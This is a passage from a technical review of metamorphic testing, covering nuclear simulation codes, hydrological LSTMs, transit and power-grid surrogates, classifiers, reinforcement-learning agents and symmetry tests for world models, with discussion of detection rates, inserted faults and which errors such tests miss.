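A larger K weakens a gene's influence, but no finite K removes it entirely. GNLab puts K into the Hill equation, a standard formula. In the equation's simplest form, a gene at level x has x/(K + x) of its full effect. At level 100, that is 67% for a weight of 1 and still about 5% for a weight of 0. The program calculated the formula correctly, so a tester checking the code against the formula would not have found a problem. The relation exposed the fault because it was based on what a weight of zero should mean, which is no influence.

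Nuclear reactor programs have few reference answers to be tested against. *A Lightweight Verification Method Based on Metamorphic Relation for Nuclear Power Software* (2022) explains that their equations rarely have exact solutions, measurements from one type of reactor don't apply to another, and the newest designs have almost no comparable programs. The paper uses 28 relations to test NUIT, a program that calculates how nuclear fuel changes as it burns. Of these, 18 come from physics and 10 from the numerical methods. For example, xenon-135 builds up for two or three days and then levels off, so within that time a longer run must produce more of it.

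Testing revealed 46 defects in NUIT, and the paper credits the relations with finding 13 of them. Some of the 46 were limits of a numerical method, such as needing shorter time steps for short-lived isotopes, rather than coding mistakes. He, Wang and colleagues (2020) found 33 bugs in five programs for designing nuclear plants, as reported in *Testing High Performance Numerical Simulation Programs*. They used five testing approaches together and named metamorphic testing as one of the two effective ones, but they struggled with high costs and a lack of physics knowledge.

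Some relations describe what users want rather than what a correct program must do. *Verification and validation of bioinformatics software without a gold standard* makes this distinction for BWA and Bowtie, two programs that match short pieces of DNA to a reference genome. Both programs violated several relations, but some of these described only what users want, and the violations of necessary relations were minor. Niu tested the US Environmental Protection Agency's storm-water model and kept even competing relations for exploration.

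### River flow in changed weather

Learned models of rivers often have to predict events for which no measurements exist. In *Reliability Assessment of Machine Learning Models in Hydrological Predictions Through Metamorphic Testing*, Yang and Chui (2021) proposed checking such predictions with metamorphic relations. They were surprised to find that a model's accuracy was uncorrelated with the consistency of its predictions.

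*Metamorphic testing of machine learning and conceptual hydrologic models* (Reichert, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compares a learned model with two conventional ones, GR4neige and HBV. The conventional models follow water through a few stores, such as snow and soil, and have a small number of parameters fitted to each river basin. The learned model is an LSTM, a neural network that carries information forward through a series of daily weather data. The researchers trained it on 671 US basins together. They fitted all the models to records from 1980 to 1995 and checked them on records from 1995 to 2010.

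The researchers scored the fit as 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the measured flow. A perfect model scores 1, and one that always predicts the average flow scores 0. The LSTM had the best scores overall. For the metamorphic tests, they picked 12 basins where all three models fitted well, four each at low, intermediate and very high altitude. Scores in those basins ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 in the first period and from 0.67 to 0.91 in the second.

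If Q is the predicted river flow, P the rainfall and T the temperature, the two tests measure

ΔQ_P = Q(1.1P, T) − Q(P, T) and ΔQ_T = Q(P, T + 1 °C) − Q(P, T).

More rain should increase flow. In warm, low basins, higher temperatures should reduce flow because more water evaporates. In high basins, higher temperatures should melt snow earlier, so flow should first rise, then fall below its old level once the snow has gone. These expectations specify only the direction of each change.

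All three models responded to extra rain as expected. With warming, the two conventional models predicted less flow in the low basins, but the LSTM often predicted more, especially during floods. In the high basins, all three showed the expected rise and fall. The LSTM's response there was smaller and smoother, but the relations do not specify how large it should be.

The experts and the conventional models rely on the same hydrology, so their agreement is not independent evidence. The LSTM had also been trained on basins in many climates, so it might have learned how vegetation and soil adapt to warmth. To investigate, Reichert and colleagues first retrained it without some basin descriptions that could stand in for temperature, such as average elevation. The response still had the wrong sign. They then trained it only on lower basins, with five random seeds for each set.

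| Basins used for training | Number of basins | Response of low basins to warming |
|---|---|---|
| All | 671 | Often more flow |
| Below 1,000 metres | 515 | Mostly more flow |
| Below 500 metres | 361 | Closer to the conventional models, but still failed |
| Below 300 metres | 211 | Mostly less flow, as expected |

All these versions fitted the records well, so Reichert and colleagues think the original LSTM was probably wrong, not the experts. Even without relying on the experts' judgment, two versions that predict opposite effects for the same basin cannot both be right. The original LSTM may have learned from snowy basins that warmth brings meltwater, and wrongly applied this to basins without snow. Removing training data is not a general remedy, though, because the fit worsened when they reduced the training set further.

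The experts' expectations were uncertain. The experts assumed that the changes in weather are too small to alter vegetation or soil. Past records don't clearly confirm or refute their expectations, because rain and temperature usually changed together. In parts of Europe and Canada, river flow fell although rainfall rose, and warming may explain this. In parts of northern Asia, flow rose with temperature although rainfall had no clear trend. At intermediate altitudes, the two patterns mix depending on altitude and latitude, so the expected response is less clear.

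Even the simple expectation that more rain means more flow has exceptions. A larger flood travels faster, so extra rain can bring the peak forward and lower the flow just after the time of the original peak. A test that required more flow at every moment would wrongly report an error there. If all the models had failed a relation in the same way, Reichert and colleagues would have suspected the experts as well as the models, but no such shared failure occurred in this study.

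### Bus stops without a bus

Zacher and Lienkamp (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Learned Spatial Surrogates for Transit Accessibility*, trained surrogates for a routing program that calculates how much a new bus network improves access to 105 kinds of destination, such as fire stations and workplaces. A city planner may want to compare many networks, but the program needs about two minutes to evaluate each one. The surrogates predict its results in about 50 milliseconds on a graphics processor. A search for the best network may favour designs that the surrogate overrates, so Zacher and Lienkamp also tested the surrogates with eight metamorphic relations on 50 sets of artificial scenes.

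They measured accuracy on 818 map squares from two German regions that they had left out of training. Their *skill* score is

(2.997 − error) / (2.997 − 1.069).

Here 2.997 is the average error from predicting no change anywhere, and 1.069 is the error that comes just from compressing the correct results into the surrogate's output format. A surrogate with a skill of 0 is therefore as accurate as predicting no change, and one with a skill of 1 is as accurate as the compressed correct results.

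In one relation, the source case has a bus route, and the follow-up case keeps the stops but deletes the lines between them. No bus can run, so the stops should add no access. The test is lenient, because a surrogate passes if the predicted gain in access is less than a third of the gain with the route. One type of surrogate, called dual-stream, processes the bus network separately from its surroundings. Three trained copies were more accurate than predicting no change, with an average skill of 0.407, but they passed this test in only 0.2% of cases.

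### Checking the relations themselves

A failed test is ambiguous if nobody has checked that the relation holds in the case at hand, as Li and colleagues point out. Zacher and Lienkamp could check their relations against the routing program, because the surrogates only have to reproduce its results. They did this in three ways, depending on the relation:

- For three relations, they turned the artificial scenes into street maps, timetables and destinations, and ran the routing program on them. One relation says that a second route almost on top of the first should add little. The program satisfied all three in every case with a large enough gain to measure.
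- For three others, including the disconnected stops, the altered scene has no working bus service. The correct gain is therefore zero by definition, and they ran the program only on the connected version.
- The last two relations multiply the numbers in the picture of the bus network by 0.25 or 4. No particular change to a timetable corresponds to this, so they treat these two as stress tests.

The checks also exposed a plausible but false relation, that doubling the number of stops along a corridor improves access. In the routing program, going from 15 to 30 stops reduced access by 18% because buses spent more time standing at stops. Zacher and Lienkamp dropped the relation before their main analysis.

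Another relation was sound but poorly scored. Moving a destination away from the route should remove the access it contributed. The original score divided the total gain with the destination nearby by the sum of the gains in both scenes, and required more than 0.75. Suppose the moved destination contributes a gain of 10 and other destinations contribute another 10. A perfect surrogate predicts 20 before the move and 10 after it, so it scores 20/30, or 0.67, and fails. The corrected score adds a third scene without the destination, so that the other gains can be subtracted. With this change, average pass rates rose from near zero to between 17% and 73%. Only 30% to 56% of the eligible cases had a large enough predicted gain to score, so even the corrected rates are a poor way to rank the surrogates.

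### Repairing a surrogate by training

Zacher and Lienkamp tried training a model on the cases it failed. They used a triple-stream surrogate, which also separates rail service from destinations. They first added scenes with disconnected stops, then scenes in which only a short stub of the route remains at one end. The correct answer in both kinds of scene is zero. The table shows averages over three trained copies at each stage.

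| Measure | Before these repairs | With disconnected stops | With stubs as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.560 |
| Disconnected stops, pass rate | 0.002 | 0.877 | 0.590 |
| No bus link to rail, pass rate | 0.001 | 0.909 | 0.574 |
| Overlapping routes, pass rate | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.702 |
| Route cut to a stub, pass rate | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.007 |

The disconnected-stop examples improved results on the tests they targeted, and all three copies passed at least 83% of them. Results on the rail test also improved, but that test uses the same edit in a different setting, so this is not evidence of a broader repair. The rise in skill is within the variation between copies, so it is safer to conclude that the repair did not harm accuracy than that it improved it.

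The stub examples barely changed the results on their own test and worsened the results on others. In two of the three copies, both connectivity pass rates dropped sharply. Average skill rose at the same time, so a developer who watched only prediction error would have considered this repair a success.

The near-zero pass rates for stubs also cast doubt on the successful repair. The repaired surrogate handled most stops without lines correctly, but almost never those with a short line attached. If it had learned that buses must connect places, it should have assigned little value to a route that goes nowhere. It may instead have learned to recognise the pattern in the new examples without learning the reason behind it.

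A repair's success can also depend on the random seed used in training. Before adding the disconnected stops, Zacher and Lienkamp trained the surrogate on fainter bus pictures so that it would respond less to faint input. Over ten training runs that differed only in their seeds, the pass rate for that relation ranged from 9% to 98.5%. A developer who trained only one copy could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion about the method.

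### Screening every test with a solver

In *Solver-Admitted Metamorphic Testing of Learned Network Optimization Surrogates*, Nair, Peng and Ravindran (2026) check each pair of cases before using it. They test three surrogates for power grids: GridSFM from Microsoft, LUMINA from Argonne National Laboratory, and GENCO. Each predicts how much power the generators should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading the lines.

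The same power grid can be described in many ways. Renumbering its connection points, called *buses*, should only renumber the predictions. Reordering the rows in the table of power lines should not change them at all. Other relations alter the description more. For example, the tester may replace a generator with two half-size ones, then add their outputs together before comparing predictions.

A pair of cases goes through these steps:

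1. Check that the relation's preconditions hold, then transform the grid.
2. Solve both versions with a conventional solver.
3. Admit the pair only if the two costs agree to one part in a billion, allowing for any known difference, and both solutions satisfy the electrical constraints.
4. Run the surrogate on both versions, undo the transformation in the second output, and compare it with the first.

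They admitted 6,370 of 6,385 pairs. All 15 rejected pairs involved splitting a generator in the smallest grid, where the solver's own answers varied too much. Checking pairs this way requires solving every case, which a surrogate is supposed to avoid, but a tester can reuse the admitted pairs. Here they were used in more than 105,000 tests of different models and training runs.

The solver finds solutions that no small change can improve, but they may not be the best overall. Results that agree with a relation therefore do not prove it. Nair and colleagues prove the relations mathematically and use the solver to catch mistakes in applying them.

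To set the tolerance, they had to separate real discrepancies from rounding errors, so they repeated borderline tests with about twice as many digits of precision. This should nearly eliminate rounding errors but leave other discrepancies unchanged. Of 53 combinations of model and relation, 36 had discrepancies caused by rounding and 17 had real ones. The smallest real discrepancy was 0.0000146, about 80 times the largest rounding discrepancy of 0.00000018.

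GridSFM violated all 13 relations on at least one of five grids, though one violation was close to the tolerance. LUMINA violated nine, and GENCO violated eight after the precision check. On the smallest grid, which has 14 buses, renumbering changed one of GridSFM's predictions by 0.30 units, about 30,000 times the tolerance. GridSFM is meant for larger grids, but it also violated this relation on grids within its stated range.

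Copies of the surrogates with random weights violated nearly the same relations. Many of the failures therefore come from the design of the networks, and training did not remove them. GridSFM, for example, uses bus numbers to assign plus and minus signs to the lines around a closed loop. Renumbering the buses flipped 13 of 25 signs, and a patch that removed this dependence reduced the discrepancy from 0.296 to less than a millionth.

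### When several answers are correct

Two different predictions for the same grid may both be correct if several solutions have the same lowest cost. Let D be the largest distance between any two correct solutions, and let the predictions lie at distances e₁ and e₂ from their nearest correct ones. The discrepancy δ between the predictions is then at most e₁ + D + e₂, so at least one prediction is wrong by

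(δ − D)/2 or more.

If there is only one correct solution, D is zero and the bound is the usual one, half the discrepancy. If correct solutions can differ by up to 4 megawatts and two predictions differ by 30, one of the predictions must be off by at least 13.

Nair and colleagues estimated D by starting the solver from 27 different points. For the released versions of GridSFM and LUMINA, the discrepancy was more than 100 times this estimate in 100 of 106 failing combinations of model, grid and relation. The true D could be larger if the search missed some solutions.

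A simpler check, comparing the power flowing into each bus with the power flowing out, would have shown that these predictions were wrong. Nair and colleagues examined 7,140 predictions from a subset of the tests, and in every one the two amounts differed by more than 0.51 units at some bus. The metamorphic tests were more useful for finding the causes, because each relation changes only one feature of the description.

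The repairs improved consistency more clearly than quality. Nair and colleagues combined three patches to GridSFM with a program that sorts the rows into a standard order, which made the renumbering discrepancies negligible and removed the row-order violations. They could show for only one of four grids that accuracy had worsened by no more than 10%. Further training seemed to help, but they often could not show that the repaired version matched the original GridSFM given the same extra training. The network itself is also still sensitive to row order, because sorting only standardizes the order in which it receives the rows.

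### Routes and random choices

They applied the same procedure to POMO, a network that plans a short tour through a set of cities. Here the solver could prove that its tours were the shortest, but one relation still broke because the program rounds every distance to a whole number. Under that relation, adding a city halfway along a road in the best tour shouldn't change the tour. Of 1,000 pairs built for this relation with 100 cities, only 578 passed the admission step.

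Rotating or reflecting the map must not change the length of the tour. POMO violated this relation in 12.7% of cases with 20 cities and 89.5% with 100. Even with 100 cities, its tours were on average only 0.35% longer than the best ones. A high violation rate therefore shows that POMO's answer often depends on the map's orientation, but it doesn't show that the tours are much longer than they should be.

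Nair and colleagues also tested DIFUSCO, which uses random numbers to look for the largest group of points in a network such that no two are directly linked. When they renumbered the points and reused the same seed, the size of the group changed in 36.4% of cases, because each random number now went to a different point. Reusing the seed was therefore not enough to make the test fair. Once they moved the random numbers along with the points, these violations disappeared.

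DIFUSCO still violated another relation. Adding an unconnected network should not change its choice in the original network, but it did in 35.6% of cases. DIFUSCO rescales its scores using all the points together, so even unconnected points affect one another's scores. Rescaling each connected part separately removed all of these violations and left the choices for all 250 original networks unchanged.

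## What share of known faults do the tests catch?

A violation reveals a fault, but not how many others the tests missed. To estimate that, testers insert faults and count how many the relations expose. In the fluid simulator, three checks exposed 5 of 10 inserted faults. Published detection rates for machine learning range from about 15% to 100%, and much of this spread comes from which faults testers insert.

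### Classifiers

Much of the early evidence concerns *classifiers*, programs that learn from labelled examples how to label new ones. *Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) tested two classifiers in Weka, a popular open-source package. *K-nearest neighbours* finds the k training examples most similar to a new example and gives it their most common label. *Naive Bayes* estimates how likely each label is from each feature separately, then combines the estimates.

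They defined 11 relations. In most of them, the tester changes the training data, retrains the classifier and compares the predictions. For example, the predicted label must stay the same if the tester reorders the features, adds a feature with the same value in every example, or duplicates every training example with that label.

Some of the relations hold only under certain settings. If two labels tie, Weka returns whichever comes first in its list, so renaming the labels can change a correct program's output. Xie and colleagues therefore set k to 1 for five of the relations, which rules out such ties.

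The relations exposed real defects in Weka's naive Bayes program, which rounded values too coarsely and sometimes predicted a label that did not occur in the training data. They also exposed 19 of 24 mutants of k-nearest neighbours and 20 of 26 mutants of naive Bayes. Seven of the 11 survivors never behaved differently from the original program in these tests. Excluding those seven, the relations caught about 90% of each program's mutants.

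One mutant overwrites a running total instead of adding to it, so the distance between two examples no longer combines all their features. On data with clearly separated classes, this mutant mislabelled 1.55% of examples, compared with 0.06% for the correct program. A developer who had only the faulty version would probably have been satisfied with 1.55%. Reordering the features changed the mutant's prediction in 7.67% of pairs, and adding a constant feature changed it in 27%.

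These detection rates depend on running many pairs. For k-nearest neighbours, Xie and colleagues used 300 random inputs, and on average only 3.65% of the pairs violated the relation being tested, across all 24 mutants and 11 relations.

The detection rate was lower in a larger experiment. In *Fault Detection Effectiveness of Metamorphic Relations Developed for Testing Supervised Classifiers*, Saha and Kanewala (2019) tested the same relations on 709 mutants of the same k-nearest-neighbours program. The relations exposed 105 of them, or 14.8%. Saha and Kanewala think the earlier mutants, which came from a selected set of code changes, did not represent the program's potential faults well.

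Their own figures are hard to reconcile, however. One tool produced 100 of the 709 mutants, and the relations exposed 35.1% of a sample of 100 from that tool. If these were the same 100 mutants, only about 70 of the other 609 can have been among the 105, which is 11%. Yet the relations exposed 43.6% of a random sample of 100 from the other tool. The true rate is therefore uncertain, but all these figures are far below the 79% that 19 out of 24 suggests.

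### Image classifiers

*Identifying Implementation Bugs in Machine Learning Based Image Classifiers using Metamorphic Testing* (Dwarakanath, Ahuja and colleagues, 2018) extended the method to a deep neural network that sorts colour photographs into ten categories. The paper also tested a simpler classifier for handwritten digits, a *support vector machine*, which learns boundaries between labels.

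One relation for the network reorders the colour channels in every training and test image, for example from red-green-blue to blue-green-red. After retraining, the network should do about as well as before, though the match can't be exact because training follows a different path and may end with different weights. Another relation, which needs no retraining, doubles every pixel value in a test image. The result must stay the same because the program rescales each image before using it.

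The relations exposed all 12 mutants of the digit classifier and 8 of 16 mutants of the network. The combined rate is 20 of 28, or 71%, which Zhang and colleagues repeat in their survey of machine learning testing. But the 12 are six mutants, each run under two settings, and all six read the label from the wrong column of the data file. Counting each of the six once lowers the total to 14 of 22, or 64%. The relations missed all four mutants that changed the network's architecture.

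Retraining also requires a lot of computation. The experiments took 163 days of computing time, even with only a tenth of the usual images. The two relations that work on an already trained network exposed 2 of the 16 mutants. This figure is more relevant for a tester who cannot retrain the world model.

### Coding errors and models that learned the wrong thing

Most of these relations test the training program, not what the model learned. The difference is easiest to see in a small model of the puck from earlier. Let x be the puck's velocity plus the push, and y its next velocity. A developer fits the rule y = wx to recorded data by least squares, so

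w = (x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + …) ÷ (x₁² + x₂² + …).

Changing the order of the recordings must not change w, because the order of the terms in a sum does not matter. If a coding error makes the program skip the last recording, a different order gives a different w when the data are noisy, and the test catches the error.

Now suppose the program is correct but the recordings come from a felt-covered table. The fitted w is 0.9, so the model will be wrong on a smooth table. Reordering the recordings gives 0.9 again, so this test passes. To expose the error, the tester needs a relation about smooth tables, such as the one in which adding a constant to the starting velocity adds the same constant to the next velocity.

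Coding errors are easier to catch because the relations that test for them follow from the algorithm and hold for any data. For the digit classifier, Dwarakanath and colleagues could treat any difference above one millionth as a bug. A relation about the environment needs a much larger tolerance, since every learned model makes some errors, and the relation itself may be false in the case being tested. A high detection rate for coding errors is therefore weak evidence of how well the same method would find gaps in what a world model has learned.

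More recent evidence suggests that relations catch more faults when they suit the type of fault. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs*, inserted faults that change what a program means, such as a broken conservation law or a flipped trajectory. Their 12 programs included surrogates and machine-learning programs. Relations matched to the type of fault scored 0.275 on average, and other relations scored 0.061, where 1 means that the relations exposed every fault.

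The difference was smaller than the preset threshold for a large effect. The programs are also tiny (each is under 2 kilobytes and outputs a single number), so the scores may not carry over to large networks. Even the matched relations missed most of the faults. Only about 5% of the inserted faults also appeared among 1,250 mutants from a standard tool, so a high score on standard mutants would be little evidence that the relations catch faults of this kind.

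### Nine relations for trained agents

*MDPMORPH* (2025) reports much higher detection rates for agents. Jiapeng Li and colleagues trained agents on three simulated tasks: balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole), landing a spacecraft (LunarLander) and walking on two legs (BipedalWalker). Each of their nine relations compares two runs of the same agent. The table groups relations that differ only in whether they add noise to the starting state, add a constant to it or multiply it by a constant. The last three columns give the average share of mutants that a relation exposed.

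| Second run | Requirement | CartPole | LunarLander | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly different start (3 relations) | Nearly the same first action | 0.74–0.77 | 0.84–0.88 | 0.79–0.94 |
| Same start, fewer steps | The longer run earns more reward | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.70 |
| Slightly different start (3 relations) | Nearly the same final states | 0.54–0.63 | 1.00 | 0.90–0.91 |
| Same start | Nearly the same sequence of states | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
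| Same start | Nearly the same sequence of rewards | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Two runs from the same start can differ because the environment is noisy. LunarLander has built-in noise, and the researchers added some to the other two tasks. The agent always takes the same action in the same state.

Eight kinds of alteration to the trained networks, such as adding noise to the weights, blocking a neuron or disabling a layer, produced 160 mutants per task, 80 for setting thresholds and 80 for the evaluation. Ten sets of 100 pairs were then run for each relation. A relation exposed a mutant if at least one pair in the set violated the relation.

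The average detection rate across the nine relations was 0.73 in CartPole, 0.93 in LunarLander and 0.87 in BipedalWalker. Together, the relations exposed all 240 mutants, and 149 mutants broke all nine. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with MDPMORPH*, by Li, Zheng and colleagues, describes a CartPole mutant with a blocked neuron. It kept the pole balanced in one run, but in another run from the same start it kept pushing the cart the wrong way, and the pole soon fell.

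Testing many pairs also raises the chance of catching a mutant. If only 5% of a mutant's pairs violate the relation and the pairs are independent, the chance of at least one violation in 100 pairs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

### Tolerances that assume a correct agent

Jiapeng Li and colleagues tuned their tolerances to the original agents' behavior rather than deriving them from what each task requires. They started each tolerance at zero, raised it whenever the original agent broke the relation, and lowered it slightly whenever the agent passed. They also used the first 80 mutants to check that the tests still exposed faults at the resulting tolerances. With the final tolerances, the original agents had no violations, even on the pairs held back for the evaluation.

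This shows only that the tolerances are wide enough for the original agents, which fail between 4% and 10% of their episodes. The procedure treats their errors as normal. The researchers acknowledge that tolerances set this way are suitable only for *regression testing*, which checks whether a new version behaves worse than an old one that the developer assumes is correct. A developer testing a first version has no such reference and would have to set the tolerances from knowledge of the task.

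One of the relations can't have a tolerance because CartPole offers only two actions, left and right. The relation therefore requires exactly the same first action after a small change to the starting state. But any agent that can balance a pole must push left in some states and right in others. Near the boundary between those states, a tiny change in the state should change the action, so a violation there would be a false alarm.

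### Would ordinary scores have caught these mutants?

Most of the mutants were so badly damaged that a tester would hardly have needed metamorphic relations to detect the faults. *MDPMORPH* also reports how often each agent completed its task in 100 random test cases.

| | CartPole | LunarLander | BipedalWalker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 95% | 96% | 90% |
| Median mutant | 0% | 53% | 0% |
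| Average mutant | 7% | 42% | 21% |
| Mutants at least as good as the original | 4 of 80 | 0 of 80 | 5 of 80 |

An agent that completes CartPole 95% of the time has about a 1 in 8,000 chance of failing three independent episodes in a row, so three episodes would be enough to raise serious doubts about the median mutant. In LunarLander, the median mutant would fail about 9 of 20 episodes, and the original about 1.

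The relations could add most in the nine cases where a mutant did at least as well as the original agent. The relations exposed all nine, but nobody has shown that these mutants were worse agents. Li and colleagues rightly argue that an agent can complete its task and still react too sharply to a small change. But a mutant may also behave differently without being worse, and a tolerance fitted to the original agent can flag the difference as a fault.

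Some of the relations come close to measuring the ordinary score. The most effective relation in CartPole compares two sequences of rewards. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step until the pole falls, so this relation amounts to comparing how long the pole stayed up.

As described earlier, a good lander that fires its engines can break the relation that a longer run earns more reward. If the fitting procedure avoids this by making the threshold negative, the relation only limits how much reward the agent may lose over the extra steps.

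None of the nine relations checks whether predictions are right, which a developer of world models would also want to know. The relations compare actions, the states the environment reached and the rewards it gave. The agents' training methods use one network to choose actions and another to estimate values. The second network has no part in choosing actions once training is over, so doubling all its estimates would leave every result in the table unchanged.

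### How realistic the inserted faults are

Changing a network after training is convenient but produces less realistic faults. For *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski collected 86 real bugs from deep-learning programs and made mutants of the corrected versions. They made some mutants by putting a fault in the data or the training program and then training from scratch. They made others by directly altering trained networks. These alterations included seven of the eight kinds in *MDPMORPH*.

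The study measured the overlap between the test inputs that exposed a mutant and those that exposed the real bug. An overlap of 1 means that the same inputs exposed both. Faults inserted before training had the highest median overlap for 64 of the 86 bugs, but the median for these faults was only about 0.15 to 0.25, depending on the kind of fault. The median for alterations to trained networks was below 0.20.

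Ahmed and colleagues judged the outputs against correct labels, not with metamorphic relations, and the bugs they studied may differ from those in reinforcement learning. Their result is still a reason to insert faults before training when testing a world model, though this takes more computing time. Jiapeng Li and colleagues estimate that retraining one agent takes about an hour and a half, so retraining all 480 of their mutants would have taken about 30 days on one machine.

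### Faults to insert into a world model

An evaluation of tests for world models should use faults that these models could plausibly have. The table lists four, each with a way to insert it before training and a relation that could expose it.

| Fault | How to insert it | Relation that could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Missing interaction: pucks pass through each other | Delete all collisions from the recordings | Putting a second puck in the way must reduce the first puck's forward velocity |
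| Wrong sign: the lander's left thruster pushes the wrong way | Reverse the recorded effect of that thruster | Reflecting the state and swapping the thrusters must reflect the prediction |
| Biased value: the right half of the corridor looks too good | Raise the recorded rewards there | Mirrored cells must have equal values |
| Ignored action: pushes have no effect | Shuffle the recorded actions | Increasing a push must increase the puck's next velocity by the same amount |

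Each fault should come in several versions, because a small difference can decide whether a relation exposes it. If both thrusters push the wrong way, the reflection test still passes. If every value in the corridor is too high by 0.2, mirrored cells still match. In the corridor example, the one-step check from the section on values is off by 0.2 next to an exit but by only 0.02 elsewhere, and a tolerance could easily hide the smaller error.

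The closest experiments each lack part of what such an evaluation needs. *MDPMORPH* inserted faults into agents, but its relations do not check predictions. The faults in the fluid simulator affected predictions, but no agent used those predictions to plan. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider damaged part of a world model by adding noise to an encoder, but they measured the effect against known states, not with metamorphic relations.

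An evaluation could combine these parts in a simulator, where the tester can calculate each mutant's true errors. Running the relations on the simulator itself would show how often they raise false alarms. The tester should set the tolerances before seeing any mutants and train each mutant several times, since two training runs can differ even without a fault. Some mutants should have an average return and held-out prediction error close to the original's, because developers' usual measures would miss those faults.

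## Which errors leave every relation intact?

For symmetry relations, it is possible to say exactly which errors a test misses. The discrepancy between two predictions equals e(gs, ga) − g e(s, a), where e is the model's error, so it is zero exactly when

e(gs, ga) = g e(s, a).

To leave every relation intact, the error must have the same symmetry as the environment. If g preserves distances, the errors in a scene and its transformed version are also the same size. Passing on every input therefore proves that the model is equally wrong in each scene and its mirror image, but doesn't limit the size of the error.

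In *Certified World Models*, Wang also proves the converse that a model must be symmetric if the transformation leaves the size of its error unchanged under every possible set of symmetric true dynamics. Equal error sizes in one environment don't guarantee symmetry. The biased puck model is off by 0.1 everywhere, yet it fails the mirror test because its error points to the right in both the original and the mirrored case.

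### How much of the error a symmetry test measures

For a reflection g, the *symmetrized* version of a model averages its prediction for the original case with its reflected prediction for the mirrored case:

F̄(s, a) = ½[F̂(s, a) + g F̂(gs, ga)].

This version always passes the mirror test, and the original model differs from it by half the discrepancy d. In *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models*, Elesedy and Zaidi (2021) prove a result that gives, for a reflection,

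mean squared error of F̂ = mean squared error of F̄ + mean of (d/2)².

The test measures only the last term. The error is the sum of a symmetric part b and a remainder c. In the mirrored case, b becomes gb and c becomes −gc, so the product of b and c changes sign. These products cancel over a case and its mirror image, which is why the two parts add up.

The result has four conditions:

- The true system has the symmetry, apart from random noise that averages zero and does not depend on the input.
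- Each case is as common as its transformed versions.
- The transformations preserve distances between outputs.
- The transformations form a *compact group*. A reflection together with "do nothing" qualifies, and so do all rotations, but shifts of unlimited length do not.

Suppose a puck's correct next velocity is 1 in one state and −1 in its mirror image, and both states are equally common. The table compares three models.

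| Predictions | Mean squared error | Discrepancy | Part the test measures | Part it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 and −0.9 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 1.4 and −1.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 1.5 and −1.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first model is off by 0.3 in one state and 0.1 in the other. Its symmetrized version predicts 1.1 and −1.1, so it is off by 0.1 in both states. Ranking the three models by discrepancy would exactly reverse their order of accuracy.

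When both states are equally common, an agent that uses F̄ instead of F̂ lowers its mean squared error by exactly the amount the test measured, though it has to run the model twice. If the agent only ever meets the first state, a model that predicts 1 for that state and −0.6 for the other makes no errors in use, while its symmetrized version predicts 0.8 instead of 1.

Using more transformations reduces the set of errors that the test misses, because an error goes undetected only if it has all of their symmetries. Elesedy and Zaidi give two examples that show how much this can matter. Suppose a value estimate is a weighted sum of ten features. If changing the sign of the first feature leaves the true value unchanged, that feature's correct weight is zero, and the test detects only an error in that weight. If reordering the features in any way leaves the true value unchanged, all ten correct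 weights are equal, and the test detects every error except a shift of all ten weights by the same amount.

### Errors that pass

More generally, if two environments both satisfy a set of relations of any kind, a perfect model of one passes all the tests when it is used in the other.

**Wrong physical constants** are a common example. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) use a pendulum whose angular acceleration is

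−ω² sin θ − γθ̇ + κu.

Here θ is the angle, θ̇ is its rate of change and u is the control input, while ω, γ and κ set the strength of gravity, damping and control. Reversing the signs of θ, θ̇ and u reverses the sign of every term, whatever the constants are. A simulator with the wrong gravity therefore passes the mirror test, and it also passes the test that compares one long time step with two short ones.

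Francisco and colleagues altered the constants and compared the resulting paths with the true ones over ten steps. All the altered simulators would pass a mirror test perfectly. But on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is as bad as predicting no motion, they averaged 0.945 with the smallest changes (at most about 10% in any constant) and 0.589 with the largest (up to a factor of 2.7).

**Constant predictions** also pass many tests, like the sine program that always prints zero. To expose them, the tester needs a relation that requires the output to change, such as the rule that a harder push produces a higher velocity.

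**A type of object missing from the model** may affect neither of the predictions being compared. Suppose a driving model has never encountered a horse and treats one as empty road. Mirroring the scene doesn't expose this error because the model ignores the horse both times. The tester could place an obstacle in the lane and require the model to predict that the car travels less far, but this exposes the error only if the tester thinks of using a horse.

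**A collapsed latent code** can make a test meaningless. If an encoder gives every situation the same code, any two codes match, and a dynamics model can predict the next code perfectly. The tester should therefore check that different situations get different codes, and compare each discrepancy with the usual distance between those codes.

**Errors shared by the model and the value estimate** cancel when the tester compares the two. Suppose the model of the seven-cell corridor predicts that the agent moves two cells per step, when the agent actually moves one. The optimal values under this model are 0.9 for cell 3 and 1 for cells 2 and 4, but the correct values are 0.81 and 0.9. The wrong values pass both the mirror test and the one-step check.

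### Networks with built-in symmetry

A network is *equivariant* if transforming its input transforms its output in the matching way. Some architectures guarantee this for any weights, even random ones. Testing such a network for equivariance only checks the software, as with the fluid simulator's node-relabelling test.

*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) tested such models on PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a block into position. The models trained on scenes from a limited range of orientations and were tested on scenes rotated into other orientations. The error score is the squared prediction error divided by the squared size of the actual change, so a model that predicts no change would score 1.

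| Model's input | Equivariant model, every orientation | Ordinary network, familiar orientations | Ordinary network, worst new orientation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | 0.0105 | 0.0166 | 0.269 |
| Latent state | 0.256 | 1.14 | 15.7 |

The equivariant model's error was the same in every orientation, as the mathematics requires. But when Wang broke the full-state results down by component, the error score was about 0.001 for the agent's position and 0.56 for both the block's position and its direction. The model was therefore poor at predicting the block, which the agent had to move, and a rotation test would not have revealed this.

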